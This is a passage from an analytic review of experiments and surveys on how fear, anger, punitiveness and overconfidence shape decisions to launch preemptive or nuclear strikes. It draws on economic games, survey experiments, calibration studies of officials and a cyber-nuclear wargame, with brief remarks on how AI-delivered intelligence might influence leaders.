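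The hormone may have made the students more defensive, but it could equally have made them more spiteful. A one-sided version of the experiment with the same spray would have settled this, but Kawada and colleagues did not run one. Their analysis of the pairs may also be relevant to cabinets. Under the rule that best fitted the pairs' choices, a firm view prevailed over a lukewarm one, but when one member wanted to attack and the other firmly wanted peace, the pair did not attack.

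The stakes varied a lot between these games. The table compares them and includes the control group from an American version by Nir Halevy, a professor of organisational behaviour at Stanford. Chipman (2017) describes that version in *The Value of Hope*. The thresholds are calculated from the stakes, assuming a player who cares only about money.

| Game | Cost to strike / loss if struck | Threshold, sure of being faster | Threshold, even race | Share who attacked |
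|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2013 | 100 / 1,000 yen | 10% | 18% | 50% |
| Chinese students, 2022 | 10 / 100 coins | 10% | 18% | 57% |
| Halevy's control group, 2017 | $0.50 / $2.50 | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| Klee and Kandinsky, 2017 | 100 / 500 yen | 20% | 33% | 19% |
| One against one, 2016 | 100 / 400 yen | 25% | 40% | 42% |
| Salt-water spray, 2019 | 700 / 2,500 yen | 28% | 44% | 14% |

In the original game, a player who waited against a randomly chosen opponent lost 500 yen on average, while one who struck lost about 325 if both players were equally likely to strike first. The suspicious players were right to strike, but only because so many players were suspicious. The game has two stable outcomes, one in which everyone expects peace and waits, and another in which everyone expects an attack and strikes. In the Klee and Kandinsky version, waiting cost 97 yen on average and striking cost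 139, so most of the attackers had probably overestimated the danger.

Attacks tend to be more common where the threshold is low, as the model predicts, but two of the 2017 games have the same thresholds and very different attack rates. Mifune and colleagues suspect that a smaller possible loss explains why fewer of their players attacked than in 2013, and they recommend testing this by varying the loss within a single experiment. They also found that 30 per cent of men attacked but only 5 per cent of women. They could not explain this gap, which had not been significant in 2013.

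### Expecting an attack and feeling afraid

These results are good evidence that people strike because they expect to be attacked, but much weaker evidence that they strike because they feel afraid. In the 2016 study, Mifune and colleagues call the expectation of an attack "fear", and *War or Peace?* (2017), a US-China version of the game, defines the word the same way. The one-sided game can't separate the two either, because taking away the opponent's button removes both the reason to expect an attack and any feeling that goes with it.

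After the Klee and Kandinsky game, Mifune and colleagues asked players how concerned they had been that their partner would press faster. On a scale of one to seven, players who attacked averaged 5.5 and the others 3.7. When asked how anxious they had been about it, attackers averaged 4.6 and the others 3.8. The gap was less than half as large for anxiety, which is closer to a feeling than concern is. Players also answered after learning the result, when attackers had a motive to remember being worried.

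Liu and colleagues asked players about their worry before revealing the result, but only after they had chosen whether to strike. Players rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed that they were worried the other person would press the red button and make them suffer more. The average was 4.9 in the two-sided game and 1.9 in the one-sided game, and worried players were more likely to strike. In a statistical model, worry accounted for part of the difference in attacks between the two versions. But the question doesn't separate fear from the belief that an attack was likely. Players could agree because they calmly expected an attack or because they were nervous about one they thought unlikely.

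A later study by the same research group, *Preemptive Strikes or not* (Song, 2023), describes three experiments with Chinese students playing in groups. In the first, players facing a potential threat reported intense fear and hope but did not attack more often. The other two experiments added punishment and leadership to make the groups more realistic, and players under threat did attack more. So the effect of fear may depend on what a group's leader or other members can do in response.

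Only Halevy tried to induce fear separately from the threat. He had people recall an emotional experience and then play a game for three dollars. A player who struck first got $2.50 and the victim got 50 cents. According to Chipman, 49 per cent of those in whom Halevy induced fear attacked, compared with 50 per cent of the control group, 51 per cent of people who had been made happy and 31 per cent of those who felt hopeful.

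The frightened group did not stand out, as it should have if fear by itself made people strike. In other experiments Halevy varied the risk of attack, and greater risk led to more strikes. Together these results suggest that the decision to strike depends mostly on the belief that the other player will attack. Hope may reduce attacks by making players expect better of each other, which would lower q, but this mechanism is a guess.

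The feeling of fear may still contribute to the decision to strike first. Halevy induced incidental fear, using a memory unrelated to the game, and players who already feared the red button may have had little room to become more afraid. Fear of a current opponent could be stronger. The 2023 commentary *Fear can promote competition, defensive aggression, and dominance complementarity* lists preemptive strikes among the possible effects of fear and argues that fear's effect on cooperation depends on the context. However, the experiments have not shown that frightening people makes them strike when their estimate of the danger stays the same.

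### When fear leads to waiting

The opposing prediction is that fear makes people cautious, so that in the threshold model it raises C as well as q. The preemptive strike game can't test this properly because striking is arguably the cautious choice, as it costs 100 yen and protects against a loss of 1,000. Testing whether fear can also keep people from attacking requires games in which striking is the more dangerous choice, or in which players have some other protection.

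Kashihara and Shimizu (2024), in *Does the Presence of Immigrants Increase Perceived Threat?*, changed both conditions at once. Their 1,153 participants in Japan could attack, do nothing or pay for a shield that blocked any attack. Striking no longer disarmed the opponent, and if both attacked, both lost everything. Only about 13 per cent attacked, while 42 to 48 per cent bought the shield, depending on whether the opponent was Japanese or an immigrant. The players were evidently worried, since the shield was useless unless the other person attacked, but few attacked. This fits earlier research, cited in the paper, suggesting that people avoid a threatening outsider if they can keep their distance and may turn to aggression if they can't.

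Attacks become very common when waiting is dangerous for a long time and a strike removes the danger for good. *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) describes a first-strike game in which two players build up earnings over many rounds, and either can "deactivate" the other in any round. The victim loses all earnings so far, earns much less from then on and can never strike back. Abbink and de Haan compared four versions of the game and found no pure nastiness, but a strong fear that the other player would be nasty. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) reports that up to 80 per cent of players struck. A player who waits has to trust the opponent again in every round, with more to lose each time. Where trust did develop, players were much less hostile.

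Abbink, Dong and Huang then added retaliation. In their experiment, 228 students in Australia played in pairs for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, players earned money and could spend one Australian dollar on a "rocket". In any round, a player could pay $1.50 to strike. A strike by the player with more rockets wiped out the other's earnings and cut their future income by 90 per cent. If the two had equal numbers, a strike ruined both, and a player who struck with fewer rockets ruined only themselves.

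When players could see each other's rockets, 13 of 29 pairs (45 per cent) ended in a strike, and nobody struck while both players had the same number. In 12 pairs both players bought a rocket every round, at considerable cost, and stayed at peace. In the other 17 one player got ahead, and 13 of these pairs ended in a strike, nine of them as soon as the gap opened. When Abbink and colleagues gave one player a head start of half a rocket, so that the sides could never be equal, strikes rose to 70 per cent of pairs. Strikes fell to 27 per cent in pairs that had the same head start but could also bargain each round, until someone struck, over how to split seven dollars. If they agreed, each player took their share instead of their ordinary earnings for the round, which together always came to less than seven dollars.

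Hiding the rockets in the equal-start version cut strikes from 45 to 10 per cent of pairs, the lowest rate of the four versions. Three of the 29 pairs ended in a strike, one of them by mistake. In 16 pairs, one player was ahead and could have struck safely but did not know it. Players still bought about as many rockets as when the rockets were visible, so they had not stopped worrying. Of those who bought rockets in the two versions without a head start, 82 per cent said they wanted insurance and fewer than 5 per cent said they wanted to strike. Apparently the same worry led people to arm in both versions, but they struck mainly when they could see that a strike would succeed. This suggests that sensors that show which of two rivals is ahead could make a crisis more dangerous even if neither side became more hostile.

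Fear of retaliation can also restrain someone who already has a grievance. Madison, Seyfert and colleagues (2019) reported in a conference poster, *Fear Not*, that aggression was highest among provoked people who had little fear of retaliation. This low fear was a lasting trait, not a mood created by the experiment. Schneider and her co-authors also saw restraint among wargame teams whose nuclear command systems were vulnerable.

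These findings are easiest to reconcile if fear pushes people towards whatever looks safest. A strike looks safest when waiting leaves a player exposed and the strike will disarm the opponent. It usually doesn't look safest if a shield is available or the opponent can hit back. This explanation is inferred from comparing different games, and it doesn't fit well with the finding that only 34 per cent of lone players struck at groups, since it implies that more should have. A direct test would frighten only some of the players and vary whether the opponent could retaliate, but none of these experiments did both.

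### From the button to a crisis

The stakes in these games are tiny. The largest endowment in the table was 3,000 yen, about 27 US dollars, and Kashihara and Shimizu's players each had 100 yen to lose. The games can't show whether larger potential losses would make people more suspicious or more careful.

Most players were students, and nearly all faced an anonymous stranger they could not talk to. In two of the Japanese studies, the instructions also avoided words such as "attack" and "defence". This keeps the researchers from suggesting an answer, but it may make pressing the button feel less serious than if it were called an attack. Governments know their rivals, can send messages and have to explain themselves afterwards. Halevy warns that his results probably apply better to everyday relationships than to governments and armed forces, where procedures may outweigh a passing mood.

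The preemptive strike game also contains no warning. Players learn nothing new during the minute, so the game measures how much people suspect strangers in general. Leaders in a crisis also start with some suspicion, but they then have to interpret radar tracks, intercepted messages and troop movements, and AI would have its most direct effect on that evidence. None of these experiments included an AI system.

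## Anger, punishment and tolerance for risk

Angry people tend to be optimistic about their own chances, so anger may affect a decision to attack differently from fear. Psychologists had long assumed that any bad mood makes people pessimistic about risk.

### Certainty, blame and control

Appraisal theory attributes the difference to how people interpret an event. *Portrait of The Angry Decision Maker* (Lerner and Tiedens, 2006) reviews studies in which angry people felt certain about what had happened and why, held another person responsible, and believed they could still do something about it. People who are unsure of the cause are more likely to feel afraid. Those who blame circumstances tend to feel sad, and those who blame themselves feel guilty or ashamed.

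In the wargame off Taiwan, the same radar signal from a Chinese fighter locking on to the ship could provoke fear or anger. A sailor who can't tell why the pilot has locked on will probably be frightened, but one who is sure that the pilot means to humiliate the Americans, and that the ship could shoot the fighter down, is more likely to be angry.

Anger and blame reinforce each other, and both can outlast the event that caused them. Lerner and Tiedens describe research in which anger from one situation made people quicker to blame others in an unrelated one. Angry people also tend to think less carefully and to be eager to act.

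If anger brings certainty and a feeling of control, it should make the world look less dangerous. Lerner and Keltner found this pattern in *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001). Fearful people gave pessimistic estimates of risk and made cautious choices, while angry people gave optimistic estimates and took more risks. Angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people. The results held both for emotions people already had and for those the experimenters induced.

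After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Lerner and three colleagues tested the same idea on a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. Fear raised people's estimates of risk and their plans to take precautions, and anger lowered both. This was also true for risks unrelated to terrorism, such as catching flu. According to ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003), people who were mainly angry rated further attacks as less likely than frightened people did but supported tougher policies, so their support can't have come from expecting more attacks. Anger was the most common reaction to the attacks, and still was when researchers returned to the same people a year later.

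### Two routes to an attack

Anger could lead to an attack because angry people want to punish the offender, or because they underestimate the risk. In the threshold model, a leader strikes when qD + R > C, and the wish to punish raises R.

The effect of optimism is less clear, because the model contains two risks. An angry leader may underestimate C, the cost of striking, which favours a strike. But the leader may also underestimate q, the chance that the enemy will attack, which weakens the reason for striking first. The angry Americans of 2001 were optimistic about the second risk, the chance of being attacked.

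If anger reduced q and C by the same proportion in a leader with no wish to punish, the decision would not change. Suppose q is 0.7, D is 100 and C is 60. The expected loss is 70 from waiting and 60 from striking, so the leader strikes. If anger lowers both q and C by a fifth, the expected losses fall to 56 and 48, and the leader still strikes. Optimism makes preemption more likely only if it affects the leader's view of the war more than their view of the enemy's intentions.

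There is some evidence that anger's effect on risk-taking depends on where the risk comes from. *Emotion, Decision, and Risk* (Kugler, Connolly and Ordóñez, 2012) compared risks from a random device with risks from another person's behaviour. With the random device, angry people took more risks than frightened people, as in the earlier studies. When the risk came from another person, angry people were the more cautious group. Holding back in a crisis means relying on the enemy to do the same, so an angry leader might be willing to take chances in battle but unwilling to trust the enemy's restraint. Both attitudes would favour striking first. This is an inference, since the experiments did not involve a choice about attacking anyone.

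### A television clip and the red button

*War or Peace?* comes closer to testing anger in a decision to preempt. In the first of its two studies, 320 students from the United States, China and Japan each played the preemptive strike game against one person from each country. The screen showed the flag of the opponent's country.

Real nationality affected how the Chinese and Japanese students played, unlike the trivial groupings in earlier versions of the game. Chinese players struck Japanese opponents 20 percentage points more often than other Chinese, and Japanese players struck Chinese opponents 25 points more often than other Japanese. The American students treated opponents of all nationalities alike.

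In the second study, 127 American adults first watched one of two edited CNN interviews, each two to three minutes long. In one, the former Treasury Secretary Hank Paulson presented economic ties between the United States and China fairly positively. In the other, Peter Kiernan, a former partner at the bank Goldman Sachs, presented them more as a contest. On a scale of one to seven, anger about China's rise averaged 3.4 among Kiernan's viewers and 2.3 among Paulson's. Kiernan's viewers then struck Chinese opponents 13 percentage points more often than Japanese ones. Among Paulson's viewers the gap was only three points, which could easily be due to chance. In the statistical analysis, anger helped explain the clip's effect, but mistrust did not.

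Yet *War or Peace?* concludes that players struck mainly out of fear, meaning the expectation of attack. When Americans in the second study imagined a one-sided game against a Chinese opponent, they rated their likelihood of striking at only 2.1 out of 7. In the first study, more than half of the players who had struck switched to a protective blue button when offered one.

These findings are compatible, because anger can change a decision that depends mostly on fear. In the second study, striking cost a player 50 cents and being struck cost 250. Viewers of each clip expected at least half of Chinese opponents to strike, so striking was the better financial choice for the average player. But players often struck less than they expected others to, and *War or Peace?* suggests that fairness or morality held them back.

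Suppose this reluctance is worth 100 cents to a player, so the full cost of striking is 150 cents. At a 50 per cent chance of attack, waiting costs 125 cents, so a calm player waits. If anger adds 30 cents to the cost of waiting, the total rises to 155 cents and the player strikes. If the opponent has no button, the only cost of waiting is the 30 cents from anger, so even an angry player waits. The values for reluctance and anger are invented, but the example shows why a player might strike only when both angry and afraid.

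The evidence for anger's part in this is fairly thin, though. People were randomly assigned a clip, but their anger was not randomly assigned, and the clips may have changed other things as well. Kiernan's viewers expected 59 per cent of Chinese opponents to strike, compared with 51 per cent among Paulson's viewers. The difference was only marginal after adjusting for expectations about Japanese players, but some of what looks like anger may still be fear. Participants were asked how angry Americans *should* feel about China's rise, so their answers may reflect opinion as much as feeling.

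### Punishment and nuclear weapons

A wish to punish can affect much larger decisions, at least hypothetical ones. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), in the Texas National Security Review, reports survey experiments in which 2,957 American adults read about an imaginary war in which Iran attacks the United States after American sanctions. The United States is winning on the ground, but it could end the war sooner by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. Some participants read that the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians and others that it would kill two million. The number of American troops who would die if the ground war continued also varied.

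This is a decision to use nuclear weapons first, in a scenario that gives people something to avenge. It is not preemptive, though, because Iran has already attacked and the United States expects to win anyway.

The survey measured punitiveness by counting how many of eight attitudes a person endorsed, including support for the death penalty and the view that some people deserve to suffer. Highly punitive people were almost five times as likely to choose the bomb as the least punitive people. Punitiveness also accounted for most of the gap between the parties. Support for the bomb that would kill 100,000 people was 44 per cent among Republicans and 21 per cent among Democrats, but among highly punitive people it was 47 per cent in both parties.

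Punitiveness is a lasting disposition rather than an episode of anger, and the survey did not induce anger in its respondents. Some of the eight items, such as those on guns, abortion and border control, may measure political outlook as much as a wish to punish. The written comments are more direct evidence of anger. Many people who chose the larger bomb, even when a smaller one was available, wrote about punishing Iran or destroying it for good.

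Even among the most punitive people, however, no more than 20 per cent chose the bomb when the survey mentioned no American deaths and the war caused only political trouble at home. More than 40 per cent chose it when the ground war would kill 100 Americans. As in the preemptive strike game, a wish to punish seems to have most effect when people also have someone to protect. Lin-Greenberg's wargame teams responded more mildly when a lost aircraft had no pilot, which fits this pattern. But the prospect of dead soldiers could also have made people angrier, and the survey can't separate the two effects.

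#### When the numbers stop registering

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* also examines how people weigh deaths on the other side. The mechanisms include the affect heuristic, the habit of judging risks and benefits by one's immediate feelings about them, and psychic numbing, in which feelings fail to keep pace with the number of victims. Across the survey, 31.6 per cent chose the bomb that would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 per cent chose the one that would kill two million, a drop of four percentage points for a death toll twenty times as high.

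The participants then chose again, this time among the ground war, the smaller bomb and the larger bomb. Among those who had first seen only the larger bomb, support for it fell to 5.1 per cent, so people can tell the two numbers apart when they see them together. But adding the smaller bomb raised the share of this group who wanted to use either nuclear bomb from 27.6 to 40 per cent, because the smaller one looked merciful by comparison. Among those who had first seen the smaller bomb, adding the larger one barely changed total support for nuclear use, which went from 31.6 to 32.2 per cent.

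In the threshold model, numbing lowers C for a leader who would otherwise count harm to enemy civilians as part of the cost. The optimism that comes with anger affects the same side of the calculation, but a leader can be numb without being angry.

### When one side's anger frightens the other

Anger also affects the people who see it. In *Emotion and Coercive Credibility in International Crises*, Yoon (2024) labelled public speeches from crises between 1946 and 1996 by hand for threats and anger. Threats did more to improve a state's chances of winning a crisis when its leader expressed more anger. This may help explain why the same country's threats sometimes work and sometimes fail. Yoon notes that Iraq ignored American threats in 1990, believed them in 1994 and ignored them again in 2003, although American power and institutions had changed little.

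Leaders may express more anger in disputes they care more about, and caring more could itself help them win. Yoon therefore also ran randomised experiments, in which participants thought an adversary was more willing to use force if its leader expressed anger. Participants also believed that angry leaders were less sensitive to what they could lose by fighting, which helped to explain the effect.

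A credible threat may end a crisis without fighting, but it can also start a war, because a frightened target does not have to give in. Yoon cites earlier work on how a threatened state may instead prepare for war, look for allies or strike first. In the model, the threat makes the target think that the speaker's C is low, so the target raises its estimate of q. If an angry speech pushes that estimate past the target's threshold, the target will strike, even if the speech was a bluff.

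Angry threats may also make it harder for the speaker to back down. In another of Yoon's experiments, a leader's anger made people at home more concerned about their country's reputation. If the frightened target puts its forces on alert, the angry side may take this as a new provocation, since angry people are quick to blame.

This spiral combines results from separate studies. Yoon's experiments measured beliefs about a leader's resolve, not fear or decisions to preempt, and his crisis data record who won. Neither shows how often an angry threat leads the target to prepare a first strike rather than concede. That probably depends on whether the target's forces are secure enough for it to wait and see whether the threat is serious.

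### What AI might amplify

Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could help cause a nuclear war without launching a weapon or even recommending a strike. Leaders already struggle to grasp what nuclear war would do, and AI can send them warnings, images and interpretations faster than they can take them in. Some of these will be false. Lillis and Cohen (2026) report in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that in spring 2026 the American military started planning a response to a false report that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

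Accurate information can also be dangerous when a frightened person interprets it. Slovic and Lin imagine an exercise in which an AI system correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official takes the movement as possible preparation for an attack.

Slovic and Lin base their argument partly on the Iran survey, whose participants had exact casualty figures and still showed numbing. This supports their claim that more accurate information alone won't make people give deaths their proper weight. The survey doesn't show that AI makes the problem worse, because it involved no AI, flood of reports or time pressure. Slovic and Lin also mention the rise to 40 per cent but not the group in which total support hardly changed, which makes the effect of comparing bombs look more general than it was.

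The part of their argument that concerns AI is therefore plausible but still untested. If a two- or three-minute television interview can make viewers angrier at China, a stream of selected images of dead soldiers might anger a cabinet even more. An experiment could give people the same crisis file either all at once or as a rapid series of AI summaries, then measure their anger, their estimate of the danger and their choice. Without measuring all three, researchers couldn't tell whether a rise in strikes came from anger, fear or confusion.

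Software could also encourage restraint. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a survey experiment by the political scientist Sharon Weiner in which more people chose not to launch nuclear weapons when "don't launch" was on the list of options. A decision-support system could always include that option, along with a vivid account of what each strike would do. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* recommends designing such systems around the limits of human judgment. It is uncertain whether this would calm an angry leader, and equally uncertain whether AI would make one angrier.

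### From the public to the president

Nearly all the people in these experiments were students or members of the public. Post, Slovic and McDermott, in *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War* (2026), argue that the results apply to leaders too, because expertise does not protect anyone from numbing or misleading comparisons. Post is a US Navy commander who used to advise on nuclear strikes.

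When researchers asked a military sample to imagine a significant military escalation against the United States, 89 per cent expected to feel high levels of anger and only 29 per cent expected to feel high levels of fear. This is a useful corrective to theories of preemption that discuss only fear. But the respondents were predicting their emotions, and soldiers may find it easier to admit to anger than to fear. The figures also don't show what the respondents would have done.

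Leaders may behave differently from survey participants because they have advisers and better information, and would have to live with the result. These differences could reduce the influence of anger, but they don't all favour restraint. *War or Peace?* suggests that honour and reputation may influence military officers more than ordinary citizens, and both can be motives for revenge. Advisers may share the leader's anger, or present only strikes as options.

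Public samples do provide direct evidence of the pressure leaders face from voters. Even a president who is not angry may have to answer to an angry public. In the Iran survey, about three in ten Americans preferred a nuclear strike to a war their country was already winning.

An average is also a poor guide to what one decision-maker will do. In the United States the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, so it matters a great deal whether the president is more like the most punitive third of the public or the least punitive third. The gap between those two groups' answers was far larger than the change in answers overall when the death toll rose from 100,000 to two million.

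## Overconfidence and the belief that a strike will work

Even a frightened or angry leader has to believe that a strike would work before ordering one. In the threshold model, this belief lowers C, the expected cost of striking, because a failed strike leaves the enemy able to retaliate.

### Too high and too certain

Leaders can misjudge a strike by rating its chances too high or by being too certain of what they know. Suppose an enemy probably has about 100 missile launchers and the air force can destroy 110. A general who thinks the air force can destroy 150 overrates its abilities. Another general knows the air force's limits but is sure the enemy has between 95 and 105 launchers, when the evidence supports only a range of 60 to 140. This general also expects to disarm the enemy. But if every number in the wider range is equally likely, the chance that some launchers will survive is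 more than one in three.

The second general's best guess of 100 is as good as the evidence allows, so the mistake is easy to miss. The mistake matters because doubt gives a leader reasons to wait for another satellite pass, keep forces in reserve or ask what happens if the plan fails.

Schub argues in *Are You Certain?* that certainty can also make war less likely when the evidence justifies it, because two states that know who would win can agree to a settlement that reflects that outcome. Certainty that goes beyond the evidence can make war more likely. He expects this error mainly where diplomats have no part in the estimates and where leaders have no combat experience. He tested the idea using declassified records of 44 occasions when the United States could have used force, from Eisenhower's presidency to Ford's.

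### Who attacks in a wargame

In the 2006 paper *Overconfidence in Wargames*, the political scientist Dominic Johnson and his colleagues tested whether overconfident people start more wars. In a networked computer game, about 200 people played political leaders in a dispute. Before playing, they predicted where they would rank among all the players. Those who launched unprovoked wars had placed themselves 60th on average, compared with 75th for those who avoided war.

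Realistic predictions would have averaged about 100, so the peaceful players were overconfident too, though less so. The players who expected to do best tended to do worst. Men were more overconfident than women, but testosterone levels did not predict expectations within either sex.

The experimenters did not assign players their confidence, however, so some may have planned to attack from the start and expected to do well because of that plan. Players may also have attacked because they saw the game as a contest to win. Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012) acknowledge this in *Dead Certain*, a follow-up that removed the contest. In it, 130 male students answered as the American president in three written crises: a hijacked airliner, a Taliban resurgence and a possible coup in Latin America. For each, they could concede, negotiate or attack, and they rated from 0 to 10 how likely their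 choice was to succeed.

Students who chose more aggressive policies were more confident in them. The link was modest, with a rank correlation of 0.19 (1 would be perfect agreement), and close to zero in the hijacking. General optimism about life had no relation to aggression, so confidence in the particular plan seems to have mattered instead.

This is evidence about confidence, not overconfidence, because nobody can say whether a plan for an imaginary coup would have worked. The choice of policy could also explain the confidence, if people want to feel surer before they choose something as risky as an attack. Johnson and colleagues reject that explanation, partly because Republicans were usually more confident than Democrats who had chosen the same policy. But none of those differences was statistically significant, so the explanation is still reasonable.

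### Confidence before and after the decision

Governments often seem fearful in peacetime and overconfident just before a war. RSIS's *The War Puzzle Revisited* (2023) gives Russia as an example. Its leaders feared for its security, yet expected a quick victory when they invaded Ukraine in 2022, and two years later their army was still bogged down there.

Johnson and Tierney (2011), in *The Rubicon Theory of War*, suggest that making a decision can itself cause overconfidence. People weigh their options fairly evenly while they are still choosing. Once they have chosen, they enter what psychologists call an implemental mind-set and concentrate on carrying out the plan. They become less open to new information, interpret it in the plan's favour and overrate their control over events. In a dispute between states, this can narrow the range of deals a government will consider and make risky war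 plans look better.

The threshold model shows why this matters for preemption. Suppose C is 60, D is 100 and a leader puts q, the chance of an enemy attack, at 0.65. The expected loss from waiting is 65, which is more than C, so the leader decides to strike and the staff begin to prepare. The decision makes the leader more optimistic, and the estimate of C falls to 40. News then arrives that some enemy units are returning to barracks, and q drops to 0.5. The expected loss from waiting is now 50, which would have stopped the strike when C was 60 but is still above the new estimate of 40. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that reassurance from an enemy works much better before a decision to strike than after it.

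According to International Security's *Crossing the Rubicon*, a policy brief on the theory, these biases are subconscious and hard to counter, so policymakers have to anticipate them. This is difficult partly because it is hard to know when a government has decided. A cabinet that orders forces to prepare "just in case" may believe it is still deliberating.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) summarises Jennifer Mitzen and Randall Schweller's theory of misplaced certainty, in which people in dangerous situations long for certainty and so become surer than they should be. This can lead to preemption, or to inadvertent escalation, which is escalation caused by a deliberate act whose effect on the other side nobody foresaw. A leader who can't bear not knowing whether the enemy will attack might conclude that it will, raising q, the estimated probability of an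 attack, from 0.5 to nearly 1. Fear could therefore produce overconfidence about the enemy's intentions.

War does not require overconfidence, though. Fey and Ramsay, two political scientists, use a formal model to show that wars can start when both sides are pessimistic about their chances, and that optimism on both sides is sometimes not enough to start one. In the threshold model, too, a leader who expects a strike to go badly will still order it if waiting seems worse.

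*Fortune Favours the Bold*, which used a computer model of war, found that overconfidence can give states an advantage, which might help to explain why the bias is so common. But a strategy that succeeds on average over many small wars is a poor guide to a nuclear crisis, where a state might not survive a single failure.

### How certain officials are

Most of the people in these experiments were students. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested the calibration of professionals, meaning how closely their confidence matched how often they were right. If a well-calibrated person gives each of a hundred statements a 90 per cent chance of being true, about ninety of them will be true.

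Friedman surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, all attending advanced military colleges. They made 63,130 judgments, including estimates of the chances that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When officials gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true 58 per cent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

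The officials had some knowledge, since the statements they rated as more likely were more often true, but their overconfidence outweighed it. Friedman scored each judgment by its squared error, so lower scores are better. An answer of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. Someone who answers "50 per cent" every time scores 0.250. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68 per cent of them did worse than 0.250.

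An error of this size could decide whether a leader strikes. Suppose a strike leads to a loss of 30 if it works and 130 if it fails. If an adviser gives it a 90 per cent chance of working, the expected C is 40. If such advice is right only 58 per cent of the time, the expected C is really 72. With D at 100, the leader will strike at any q above 0.4, even though the threshold should be 0.72. This calculation assumes that officials judge military plans as badly as they judged Friedman's statements, which his survey can't establish.

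Officials also tended to think an event more likely when a question suggested it. Friedman asked half of one sample how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half how likely the reverse was. The two average answers should add up to 100 per cent, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110. So if a president asks "Will they attack?", the answer may put the chance of an attack about ten points higher than the answer to "Will they hold back?" would imply. Friedman suggests considering several explanations at once. American analysts could have done this in 2002, when they concluded that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for enriching uranium, but Iraq was using them for rockets.

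Overconfidence can also discourage a strike. When officials gave a statement a 10 per cent chance of being true, it turned out to be true 32 per cent of the time. A leader who confidently dismisses an attack as unlikely may therefore be in more danger than they think, and better calibration would raise q, their estimate of the probability of attack.

Friedman also asked for forecasts, whose answers nobody knew when he wrote the questions, and the officials were even more overconfident about those than about facts. So his results can't be explained just by the tendency of quizzes to include surprising facts, which make anyone look overconfident. A better objection is that the officials answered quickly and alone. An earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found them *under*confident, so careful procedures may correct the bias or even reverse it. Friedman replies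 that first impressions still influence later judgments, and that leaders in a crisis often have no time for careful procedures.

Before answering, some officials spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier groups. Their scores averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the rest, where lower is better. This was a real improvement for so little effort, but they still did worse than if they had answered "50 per cent" throughout.

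### A wargame about hacking nuclear command

The cyber and nuclear wargame by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer is the largest test of whether fear or confidence is the greater threat to crisis stability. It divided 580 players into 115 teams and gave some teams a reason to be afraid, others a reason to be confident, and others both. It did not induce or measure emotions, and it included no AI adviser or AI weapon.

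Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of "Our State", which faced an equally strong nuclear power called "Other State". The players ranged from students to a former head of state. About 71 per cent were American, and more than half had at least fifteen years of professional experience.

In the first scenario, Other State stirs up a revolt in a region of Our State, declares the region its own and threatens to use any means to keep it, including nuclear weapons. In the second, Other State invades and mobilises its nuclear forces, and players learn that it is considering using them preemptively.

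Every team received two handouts about nuclear command and control, meaning the people, sensors and communications a state uses to warn and order its nuclear forces. In the handout on Other State's system, some teams read that they had a way to hack it, with a high probability of success, and that this would stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. They also read that the access might not last and that Other State might eventually trace the attack. The other teams read that they had no such access.

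The other handout was about the team's own system. Some teams read, in almost the same words, that Other State could do this to them and that it was unclear how to fix the problem. Others read that they had no vulnerability. The organisers assigned the handouts at random, which produced four groups: teams with only the hacking tool, only the vulnerability, both, or neither.

Schneider and colleagues set out three rival hypotheses. The first is that uncertainty and fear cause preemption, so vulnerable teams should be the quickest to use nuclear weapons or put them on alert, because they might soon lose control of those weapons. The second is that uncertainty makes people careful, so the same teams should hold back most. The third is that the danger comes from misplaced certainty, so teams with the tool should be the most aggressive, whether or not they are vulnerable themselves.

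### What the teams did

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. Most relied on diplomacy, sanctions and defensive moves, and many wrote that they wanted to return to the status quo. In the second scenario, 85 per cent of teams launched air attacks and 81 per cent put nuclear forces on alert, but only 9 per cent used nuclear weapons, and all of the teams that did so had the hacking tool.

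| Group | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the tool, first scenario | Used the tool, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Tool and vulnerability | 38% | About half the rate above | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had no tool | Had no tool | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had no tool | Had no tool | 0% |

In the second scenario, almost 90 per cent of the teams with the tool went on nuclear alert, and the teams with only the vulnerability were the least likely to do so. In surveys, 60 per cent of the players in this last group said after the first scenario that the vulnerability led to nuclear restraint, and 48 per cent said so after the second. No team's plan listed fear of being hacked as a reason for using nuclear weapons.

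These results count against the first hypothesis, support the third, and give some support to the second. They also fit the findings from Abbink, Dong and Huang's rocket game, in which worried players armed themselves but struck mainly when they could see that a strike would succeed.

The tool also encouraged other kinds of attack. In the second scenario, 43 teams described a counterforce campaign in their written plans. Twenty planned only to hack Other State's nuclear command, and 19 planned to combine the hack with other attacks, such as air strikes or special forces raids. Only four planned a campaign without hacking, and none of them had received the tool. One team planned to hack the command system, destroy the nuclear weapons with conventional attacks, retake the lost territory and make the enemy surrender.

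#### How many teams lie behind 21 per cent

The percentages fit groups of about 28 or 29 teams. If so, 21 per cent is about six teams and 11 per cent is about three, so the main finding on nuclear use depends on nine teams.

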